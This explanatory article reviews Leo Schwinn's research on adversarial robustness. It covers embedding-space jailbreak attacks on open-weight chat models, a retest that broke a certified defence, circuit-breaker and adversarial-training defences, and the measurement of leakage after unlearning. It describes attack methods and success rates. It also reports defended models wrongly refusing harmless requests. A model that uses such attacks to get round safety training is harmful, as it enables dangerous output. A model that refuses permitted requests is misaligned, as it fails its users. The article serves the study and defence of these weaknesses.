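# Leo Schwinn on embedding-space attacks and the evaluation of language model robustness

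## Leo Schwinn's work and what a robustness claim says

Leo Schwinn is a machine learning researcher at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on adversarial robustness, which is how a model behaves when someone chooses its input to make it fail. The field developed around image classifiers, but since 2023 much of Schwinn's research has concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially the tests researchers use to decide whether such a model is safe. A research group makes a robustness claim when it reports that its model withstood an attack. How far the claim can be trusted depends on which attacks the group tried and what it allowed them to do.

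Schwinn studied medical engineering at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) and stayed for a doctorate under Björn Eskofier. According to FAU's profile page, *Dr. Leo Schwinn*, the doctorate ran from September 2019 to November 2022 and overlapped with a research stay at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, from January 2022 to January 2023. Schwinn then worked as a postdoc at FAU and as an engineer at Robert Bosch, on computer vision for autonomous driving. In November 2023 Schwinn joined Stephan Günnemann's Data Analytics and Machine Learning group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Schwinn is now a lecturer at TUM, which still listed Schwinn as a member of the group in August 2026. Munich NLP's 2025 talk announcement, *Adversarial Threats and defenses in LLMs*, says Schwinn then held a visiting position at Mila with Gauthier Gidel, a co-author on several of the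 papers discussed below.

Schwinn wrote almost all of this work with co-authors. In this field, the first author usually did most of the work and the last author supervised it. Schwinn is first author of six of the 26 papers in ML Anthology's publication list *Schwinn, Leo*, and last author of another six.

### Adversarial examples and two early projects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and worked out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Then they moved each pixel a tiny step in that direction. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet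 classified it as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the two images side by side.

Random noise of the same size would hardly ever do this. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robustness guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that such alterations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A classifier can therefore pass many ordinary tests and still fail as soon as someone deliberately looks for a bad input.

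One response is to detect bad inputs as they arrive. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, built a detector that does this without retraining the network. For a given class, the gradient gives, pixel by pixel, the small change that would most increase the network's error if that class were the right answer. The detector computes this gradient for every class and compares the gradients in pairs. When the network has correctly recognised a handwritten 7, the gradients for the other nine digits point in roughly the same direction, away from the gradient for 7. When the picture has been attacked, or is of a kind absent from the training data, the gradients for the other classes point in more varied directions.

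The team set the detector to let through 95 percent of the genuine, correctly classified inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it caught 92.6 percent of the inputs from a strong standard attack, while a simple check of the network's confidence caught none.

For a harder test, the team designed an attack to fool both the network and the team's own detector. Detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.7 percent. But this attack changed the network's answer on only 1,354 of 10,000 pictures, while the standard attack had changed it on all of them. By these figures, the purpose-built attack got about 410 pictures past both network and detector, and the standard attack about 740. An attacker who knows the detector should never do worse than one who ignores it, so the purpose-built attack was probably not very good. Schwinn and colleagues warned that their attack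 might suffer from known pitfalls and invited other researchers to build better ones.

A certified defence settles such doubts by proof, within limits. Brau and colleagues explain one family of these defences, networks whose output scores can change at most *L* times as fast as the input does. (The number *L* is the Lipschitz constant.) Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin *M*. Then no change to the input smaller than

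$$r = \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the network's answer, where the size of a change is its Euclidean length over all pixel values. With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the safe radius *r* is about 0.14. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, that is close to 36/255, a radius that researchers often use for comparison.

*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (NeurIPS 2024), by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues with Schwinn as last author, tests how far extra training data can improve such guarantees. A first version circulated in 2023 as *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. The researchers added up to ten million pictures from an image generator to the 50,000 real training pictures of CIFAR-10. Their best network classified 69.05 percent of the test pictures correctly with a certificate of radius 36/255,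 3.95 percentage points above the previous record. Under a harsher rule, which lets every colour value shift by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the best figure was 41.78 percent, a gain of 1.39 points. Adding more than a million generated pictures brought little further improvement.

The guarantee is firm, but it covers a modest share of pictures and only very small changes. A certificate for radius 36/255 gives no protection against someone who rotates the picture. It also guarantees only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, a certificate may be valid even when the network is confidently wrong about a picture, so the percentages above count only pictures that the network both classifies correctly and certifies.

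### Why image defences failed when others retested them

Most defences come without a proof of robustness. The most common is adversarial training, in which developers compute attacks against the model during training and teach it to resist them. Ideally, each attack would be the worst possible, but in practice the search finds a bad input with no guarantee that it is the worst. Tests of the finished model have the same limitation. Although a successful attack proves a weakness, a failed one may only mean that the tester searched badly, so measured robustness is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

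In image research this limit was often far too generous. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, recall that later evaluations found most newly proposed defences to be flawed, often by using standard attacks that were already available to the inventors. Brau and colleagues describe the same cycle and add that the attack that broke a defence was sometimes no stronger than earlier ones, only better tuned.

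A recurring technical reason for overestimated robustness is that most attacks follow the gradient, and some defences do little more than make it noisy or useless. These attacks then fail even though the harmful input still exists, and an attacker with a different and often simpler objective finds it. Schwinn and colleagues also blame habit, because researchers were slow to adopt good testing practices that others had already documented.

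### The terms for language models

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and all further computation runs on these vectors. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token and builds its answer one token at a time. Before release, developers usually add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malicious software. Most attacks on language models aim to make the model answer such requests anyway.

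The panda trick does not carry over directly to text, because there is no word one thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker who can only type has to search through actual text, which researchers call a discrete attack. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect, an attacker can also use all the vectors and gradients.

The image certificates do not apply to language models either. These models rely on attention layers, which weigh every token against every other. Brau and colleagues explain that a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no number *L* to put into the formula. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no certificate for a model of this type at radii comparable to those of the image networks.

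A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. It also needs to state how successful attacks are counted. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack works, but "works" can mean on a single attempt or on any of many. Chatbots usually draw their answers partly at random, so the difference is large. If a request yields a harmful answer on 2 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A developer might report 2 percent and a critic 64 percent for the same model.

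### The argument of "Old and New Threats"

Schwinn was first author of the paper on language models subtitled "Old and New Threats", which appeared in October 2023. The team presented it at a NeurIPS workshop on failures in machine learning. Earlier that year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had found that existing text attacks struggled against safety-trained models, and had guessed that better ones would succeed. Andy Zou and colleagues then produced such an attack. They computed it on fairly small open models and found that it also worked on the largest commercial ones. The first defences followed within weeks.

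Schwinn and colleagues saw language model research starting to repeat the history of image research. They argued that if language model researchers tested their defences as loosely as image researchers had, the field would spend years correcting its own results while companies deployed defences that did not work. They proposed that researchers specify the threat model for every evaluation along six dimensions.

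| Dimension | From the tightest setting to the loosest |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) | written to block this attack; a fixed standard text; none |
| Input | the attacker adds text to a fixed request; the attacker may rewrite the whole message |
| Modality | text only; also images or audio |
| Target | one exact response; any response that fulfils a given request; any unwanted behaviour |
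| Token budget | a set number of tokens; no limit |
| Attack stage | text; the embeddings themselves, on open models |

Small differences in the constraints on an attacker can change a result considerably. Two groups that test the same defence but allow the attacker different numbers of tokens may report figures that can't be compared. The paper recommends keeping the constraints as loose as is reasonable, because a defence that holds only under tight ones will probably break when they are relaxed. The attack in the last row was the least familiar at the time. The paper includes a first sketch of this embedding-space attack, which optimises the input vectors directly without requiring them to correspond to words.

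For test questions, the same paper recommends small, simple, shared collections of harmful requests, which seems like the opposite approach. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and text attacks in 2023 were still slow and weak, so the greater risk was that researchers would get the evaluation wrong. Shared collections reduce that risk, but researchers may tune their defences to them. Schwinn and colleagues proposed comparing results on old and new collections to detect this. The trade-off was sensible for 2023, though Schwinn and co-authors later became much more critical of the field's test sets and of the models that grade the answers, notably in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

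To show how easily an evaluation goes wrong, the team retested a defence that Aounon Kumar and colleagues had published, with a certificate, about a month after Zou's attack. The defence passes every stretch of the user's message to a second model, which judges whether that stretch is a harmful request, and the system refuses if any stretch is judged harmful. The reasoning behind the certificate is sound. If an attacker adds text to disguise a plainly harmful request, the original request is still one of the stretches, so the system refuses at least as often as the second model recognises the bare request.

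It assumes, however, that the attacker starts from a request the second model would recognise, which real attackers don't have to do. Schwinn and colleagues tried a case where this assumption did not hold, and the target model gave a harmful answer without the second model flagging anything. The work took them less than a day. They acknowledged that it was not a full evaluation (the defence's code was not yet public), and a single successful attack does not show how often the defence would fail in use.

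They concluded that the certified claim was broken. Strictly, the theorem is still valid, but its premise fails. The theorem covers disguised versions of recognisable requests, not adversarial prompts in general. An image certificate is limited in the same way, but its limit is a number, such as 36/255, reported next to the result. Here the limit was an assumption about how attackers behave, which the evaluation never varied. Schwinn and colleagues thought the evaluation should have tested the defence against requests written to get past it and against attacks with no explicit request.

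## Testing safety training and defences when the weights are public

Most companies offer their chatbots as a service, so an outsider can only send text. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also set its input vectors directly. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the model operates on vectors, not words. It will therefore process any vector of the right length, even one outside the limited set of embeddings for its vocabulary.

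In an embedding-space attack, also called a soft prompt attack, the attacker picks the opening of a compliant reply, leaves the model's weights fixed, and adjusts some extra input vectors until the model gives that opening a high probability. A model that has started to comply usually carries on, producing the harmful content from what it learned in training rather than from anything the attacker supplied.

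Optimising embedding vectors is much easier than searching for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 20 of them, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of swapping one token for another, so a discrete attack has to try a great many candidates. Vectors can be changed in small steps, for which the gradient is a good guide. But the resulting vectors match no words, so an attacker can't type them into someone else's chatbot.

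### The results of "Soft Prompt Threats"

In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues expanded the 2023 sketch into a full evaluation. Their preprint from early 2024 covers three small chat models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral) and LlamaGuard, a model that flags harmful content. For the NeurIPS version later that year, they added newer models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and two models with the circuit-breaker defence.

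The attack almost always succeeded if any one of several attempts counted as a success. In the preprint, it worked on every request for every model, except in one configuration on Vicuna, where it worked on 99.4 percent. In the NeurIPS version, which allowed 20 attempts per request, it worked on 100 percent of requests for all the models attacked. On average, it took 1 to 1.5 seconds per request, while the text attacks in the same comparison took from 3.5 minutes to more than half an hour.

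The attack's success rate here also depends on which answers are counted. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues report a rate of 68.5 percent on Llama 2 if they count only the first answer that begins as the attacker wanted, and 100 percent if they count any answer generated during the attack.

"Success" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. The preprint counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while the NeurIPS version used a judge model. The answers were fluent by a standard statistical measure, but neither version checked whether they were correct. The experiments therefore show that the models stopped refusing, but not that they gave dangerous and accurate help.

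The weakness has persisted since the models of 2024. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports that six common open-weight models gave unsafe answers to every prompt in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

### What the attack adds to fine-tuning

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on harmful examples. Researchers already knew that this removes safety training. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with embedding-space attacks on Llama 2. For the attack, they optimised a single set of vectors on some requests and tested it on others.

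In the preprint, the embedding-space attack worked on 93.6 percent of the unseen requests and the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8 percent, a difference of about 19 requests in a test set of about 390. The NeurIPS version uses a different collection of requests and reports 91.6 percent for the attack and 88.8 percent for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is unlikely to score exactly the same on two different collections, so the 88.8 figure may have been carried over from the preprint. The comparison also involves only one short fine-tuning run, and a longer one might have closed the gap.

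The attack therefore seems to add little danger. It needs less memory and fewer steps than fine-tuning, and no harmful training examples, but it requires the same access. A fine-tuned model is also more convenient for a malicious user, who can prompt it with ordinary text and share it with others.

One experiment suggests that attacking an open model could help someone attack a closed one. Replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest real tokens did not produce a working text attack. But when Schwinn and colleagues asked the compromised Llama 2 to write text attacks, these succeeded on 43.6 percent of unseen requests. Without the embedding-space attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write them. The team did not test whether a fine-tuned model would write them equally well, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't.

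The embedding-space attack is more valuable as a test. It is fast, and it doesn't change the weights, so whatever it brings out was already in the model. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and may add new content from the training examples. This is also why Schwinn and colleagues used the attack on models from which information had supposedly been removed.

### Training a model against the attack

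If an attack takes a second, developers can afford to run it thousands of times during training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, with Schwinn as last author, built a defence on this idea. They started from the usual formula for adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

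Here *x* is an input, *y* the output the developer wants, and *δ* the attacker's change to the input. *T(x)* is the set of changes the threat model allows, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far the model *f* is from giving *y*. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimum, which adjusts the parameters *θ* to keep the loss low even under that change.

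For language models, the attacker wants one particular harmful reply *ŷ*, so the search looks for the *δ* that makes *ŷ* most likely. Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding in the request move by at most a small distance *ε*. They then train the model on three terms together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{utility}}\big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\big]$$

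The "toward" loss rewards the model for refusing under attack, and the "away" loss rewards it for making the harmful reply unlikely. The utility loss is computed on ordinary conversations without an attack and rewards normal answers.

Suppose that under attack the model has a 1 percent chance of refusing and a 50 percent chance of giving the harmful reply. The toward loss is 4.6 and the away loss is −0.7, for a total of 3.9. If training changes the probabilities to 90 percent and 0.1 percent, the losses become 0.1 and −6.9, and the total drops to −6.8.

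The away loss can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. In early trials it tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The team therefore set cut-offs beyond which lowering either safety loss further adds almost nothing to the training objective. They called this method CAT, for continuous adversarial training.

Their second method, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy *f*₀ of the original:

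$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Training minimises the squared distance between *h* and a fixed target, 1/(2*β*). With *β* = 0.25 the target is 2, which means the model under attack should favour the refusal over the harmful reply about 7.4 (e²) times as strongly as the original model did without an attack. Overshooting the target is penalised as much as falling short, so training puts less pressure on the model to refuse everything.

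CAPO and CAT need far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that computes text attacks during training. R2D2 needs about 165.6 million passes through the model, while CAPO needs 552,960 and CAT 234,000. The headline figure of 299 times less computation is for CAPO, and the ratio for CAT is about 708.

Xhonneux and colleagues then tested the models against text attacks not used in training. GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses gradients to search for extra tokens. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

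| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
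| Zephyr 7B | original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Robustness to small changes in the embeddings clearly carried over to text in most cases. When the team ran the same kind of training without the attacks, the models hardly improved, so the gain came from the attacks. The exceptions involved PAIR, which still succeeded on 77.5 percent of requests against Mistral and did as well as before against Phi-3-Mini with CAT. Phi-3-Mini with CAPO had a perfect score, but it was tested on only 40 requests, so the true success rate of attacks against it could be as high as about 7 percent.

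Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the harmless requests as commands, in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests used for training. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they used the model's chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

CAT's advantage over R2D2 was less clear when the team asked the models 5,700 exam questions in chat format. The R2D2 model refused 308 of them, and Zephyr with CAT refused 217. None of the other models with CAT or CAPO that they tested this way refused more than 20.

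The most important result for judging an open-weight model is in the appendix. During training, each embedding could move only a distance *ε*. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed that limit, the embedding-space attack again made every model, including the adversarially trained ones, produce the compliant opening. They present this as a sanity check, because it shows that the defence does not simply spoil the gradients, as many failed image defences did. It also means that the training, which protects against people who type text, does not protect against people who hold the weights.

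### How well embedding attacks predict text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding-space attacks and its loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. They suggest that embedding-space attacks, which are faster, could stand in for GCG. They don't state how many models they used for this figure, but the two values imply that there were four. With four data points, the p-value of a correlation *r* is exactly 1 − *r*, so 0.0075 corresponds to *r* = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. Five points would give a p-value of about 0.001, and more points would give a smaller one.

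The correlation is therefore based on four models, all versions of Gemma. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to almost 1. The relationship is probably real, but the data give little indication of how strong it is and no evidence about whether it holds for other models.

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, including Schwinn, ran a much larger check in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025). They attacked 33 open models with six text attacks on 300 harmful requests, making more than seven million attempts in all. They then compared how well quick tests predicted the combined success of the six attacks. The best linear correlation was 0.87, and the best rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, was 0.94.

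The embedding-space attack gave a better linear fit than sending each harmful request unchanged. For ranking the models, however, the best predictor was the number of these plain requests each model answered, provided there were at least 50. Few models with any robustness comply with a plain request, but the rare failures are informative. With fewer requests, the embedding-space attack predicted the ranking better. It took about 5 seconds per request and the plain request about 1, compared with 1,731 seconds for the six text attacks.

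These are good correlations for such quick tests, though the study covered only small models, and many of the 33 were fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3 model. A developer can use a quick test to help choose between versions during training, but not to certify the chosen one.

Why should training on vectors that match no words help against words at all? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical answer. They studied a simplified model, a linear transformer that receives *N* worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker may shift the last *M* examples by up to *ρ* each. For a model trained against embedding changes of size *ε*, they proved that the expected error under attack is at most

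$$O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The *σ* are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger *ε* increases the denominator and so lowers the limit on the error, even though the attacker in the formula changes the inputs rather than the embeddings.

This is a mechanism in a toy model, and the bound is loose. Fu and Wang's experiments on real models used *ε* = 0.05, which adds only 0.000006 to the denominator. That matters in the formula only if the smallest singular value is about as small as *ε*. The scales of the toy model and a real one are not directly comparable, but the theorem does not explain how large the effect is in practice.

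They independently retrained six models with CAT. GCG's average success rate fell from 74.6 to 7.4 percent on Mistral and from 41 to 23.6 percent on Llama 2. The retraining sometimes made models much less useful. A judge model rated Mistral's answers above those of an older reference model 91 percent of the time before CAT and 16 percent afterwards. For Qwen2.5, the figure fell only from 91 to 77 percent.

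Fu and Wang proposed a variant that also evens out the singular values. It roughly doubled Mistral's score, to 29 percent, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 46 to 30 percent. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) build on CAT and CAPO differently, by giving more weight to the attacks that a model handles worst. They still describe language models in general as vulnerable to new attacks.

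### The circuit-breaker retest

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative to adversarial training in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever the input. If training disrupts those states, the developer does not need to foresee the attack.

Their method trains the model on harmful and harmless texts. On harmful text, it turns the model's internal vectors away from their directions in the original model. The loss is the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors, which falls from 1 when they point the same way to 0 when they are perpendicular, and training stops pushing them apart at 0. On harmless text, a second loss penalises any distance between the old and new vectors. A model that begins a harmful answer should lapse into incoherence or refusal.

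In the first results, circuit breakers lowered the average attack success rate over ten test conditions, most of them text attacks, from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama 3. Zou and colleagues also included an embedding-space attack, whose success rate fell from 92.1 to 15.7 percent on Mistral and from 80.4 to 9.6 percent on Llama 3.

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the embedding-space test on both models and succeeded on 100 percent of requests (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). The original test was too weak and sampled too few answers. In the NeurIPS version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, a single set of vectors also worked on 97.5 percent of unseen requests for the Mistral model and 96.25 percent for Llama 3, so an attacker does not need a new search for each request.

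Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that this threat model is unrealistic for closed models, whose users cannot set the input vectors, and recommend the attack there as a sanity check. Zou and colleagues had already called it "an unrealistically strong threat model" in a note to their results, but elsewhere in the paper they offered the attack's low success rate as evidence about worst-case attackers. The retest overturned that claim, but the results against text attacks still stand. With circuit breakers in place, for example, GCG worked on 11.2 percent of requests against Mistral and 2.5 percent against Llama 3.

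Nafis tried to reproduce the retest and got lower figures. *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, an unpublished and undated manuscript from Syracuse University, reports 18.3 percent for the original attack on the Mistral model and 52.8 percent for the stronger one. The judge model misjudged 16 percent of the answers that Nafis checked by hand. The lower figures are weak evidence against the figure of 100 percent, since a less thorough search would also produce them. They do support Schwinn and Geisler's conclusion that the first test gave far too favourable a picture.

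Nafis also sent the models 500 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The circuit-breaker versions apparently answered only about half of them, while the originals answered nearly all. (The graph labels these figures as refusal rates, but the argument makes sense only if they are answer rates.) On ordinary user conversations, Zou and colleagues had found a small rise in refusals, from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama 3.

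Zou and colleagues helped Schwinn and Geisler with the retest but do not seem to have published a formal reply. When their paper appeared at NeurIPS later in 2024, they still wrote in the abstract that the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Their results give that claim some support against attackers who can only send text prompts, but it is wrong for models whose weights anyone can download.

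## Testing whether a model has forgotten

Safety training is meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen information, ideally because the information is gone. Privacy law is one reason to do this, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and a developer can't retrain a large model from scratch for every request. Developers may also want to remove copyrighted books or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

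In the strictest sense, an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the data. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. Most work on these models uses an easier test and checks whether the model still answers questions about the material. Researchers usually ask each question once, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt.

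A wrong answer under greedy decoding shows only that another answer was more probable than the right one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 45 percent to a wrong name and 40 percent to the right name. Greedy decoding produces the wrong name every time, but a chatbot that samples its answers will produce the right name in about two of every five attempts.

### The Harry Potter test

Schwinn and colleagues tested this in *Soft Prompt Threats* on a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 55 questions, each with a short answer that a keyword search could detect. They used the embedding-space attack to elicit an opening phrase that did not contain the answer, so any correct answer had to come from the model.

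| Model | Test | Attempts per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | plain question | one | 34.5% |
| Unlearned | plain question | one | 3.6% |
| Unlearned | repeated sampling | any of 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned | embedding-space attack | any of many | 30.9% |
| Unlearned | attack and sampling combined | any of many | 38.2% |

The unlearned model answered 2 of the 55 questions when asked plainly and 17 under attack. Sampling alone, which needs no access to the weights, did almost as well. The combined figure of 38.2 percent is higher than the original model's, but it counts a question as answered if any of many attempts succeeds, while the original model had only one attempt. The original model would probably also have scored higher with as many attempts, so the difference does not show that the unlearned model knows more.

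The attack also worked on questions it had not been optimised for. When the team computed one set of vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, the model answered 28.6 percent of them. Adding more vectors made the attack less effective, probably because the search then fitted the opening phrase too closely.

The team ran a second test on TOFU, a benchmark by Pratyush Maini and colleagues with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from training on the benchmark. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the whole set and then applied two standard methods to make it forget 1 percent of the set. They measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.26 to 0.28 for plain questions and 0.49 to 0.54 under attack.

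This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter result. A TOFU answer is a full sentence in which only a few words are secret, so an answer can overlap heavily with the reference and still get the secret wrong. The attack scores also draw on a set of responses per question, which raises them if the best one counts. (The paper says it takes the minimum over the set, presumably a slip for the maximum.)

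### Picking out the right answer

An attacker who gets a hundred different answers from a model still has to work out which one is right. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov, Schwinn and a fourth author studied this problem in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024). They used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction while it answers, to make correct answers more frequent. They sampled 2,000 answers per question and scored each one by how often its most common word appeared across the whole sample.

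They then measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 62 Harry Potter questions, the original model reached 0.98, while the unlearned model reached 0.75 without steering and 0.92 with it.

The method failed on narrower facts. On 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors, who stand in for private individuals, steering did not make correct answers more common and sometimes made them rarer. It also failed to recover single facts, such as a person's nationality, that another method had overwritten.

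Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model has many routes to a famous fictional world but only one or two to an obscure author's birthplace. That is plausible, but the three tests used different models and unlearning methods, so the breadth of the topic may not explain the difference in results. The failure to recover the narrow facts also doesn't show that the model has forgotten them, since the embedding-space attack had raised the scores on TOFU, though on a different model.

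### Putting a bound on leakage

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) developed a framework for deciding how many clean answers a tester needs before calling a model safe. They presented it in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, which appeared at ICLR 2025. The tester fixes a prompt, samples *n* independent answers and gives each one a leakage score. From these scores, the tester computes an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, 1 − *α*, for any output distribution the model may have.

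In the simplest case an answer either leaks or doesn't. If *S* of the *n* answers leak, the bound is

$$M_{\text{bin}}=B(1-\alpha;\;S+1,\;n-S)$$

where *B* gives quantiles of the beta distribution. Statisticians have used this bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, since 1934. When nothing leaks, it simplifies to

$$M_{\text{bin}}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

The reasoning is short. A model that leaks with probability *p* gets through *n* answers without a leak with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to *α*. At 95 percent confidence, *α* is 0.05:

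| Sampled answers, none of which leaks | Upper bound on the leak probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

If one sampled answer doesn't leak the information, the model's leak rate could still be almost anything. A greedy answer gives no bound on that rate, because it is not a random draw. If 10 of 1,024 sampled answers leak, the observed rate is just under 1 percent and the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.65 percent.

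For leakage that comes in degrees, such as word overlap with a secret text, the framework bounds the probability of a score above any threshold *x*:

$$M_{\text{gen}}(x)=1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

*Fₙ(x)* is the share of sampled answers that score *x* or less. If 50 of 1,024 answers, or 4.9 percent, score above 0.5, the square root adds 3.8 points at 95 percent confidence, giving a bound of 8.7 percent. The margin is wide because it covers every threshold at once. With 1,024 answers, the bound can't fall below 3.8 percent even if none scores above *x*, and lowering it to 0.3 percent would take more than 160,000 answers. A tester who needs only one threshold and chooses it in advance can get a tighter bound by counting answers above it as leaks and using the binary bound.

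Scholten and colleagues applied the binary bound to the Harry Potter model, this time at 99 percent confidence. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but the bound was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. (This is a different measure from the 38.2 percent in the attack results.) The high bounds reflect actual leaks. With 1,024 answers per question, a bound above 10 percent requires about 80 leaks, so the model gave the answer away in roughly 8 percent or more of its attempts at these questions.

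The same procedure can test safety training if harmful answers count as leaks. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, three small models looked mostly safe under greedy decoding, but sampling turned up harmful answers that greedy decoding had missed.

The three researchers acknowledge that each bound covers only one fixed prompt. Rephrasing the question or adding an attack to it changes the distribution of answers. The bound also depends on how the tester samples. The team sampled only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90 percent, so their bounds do not apply when a user also allows rarer tokens.

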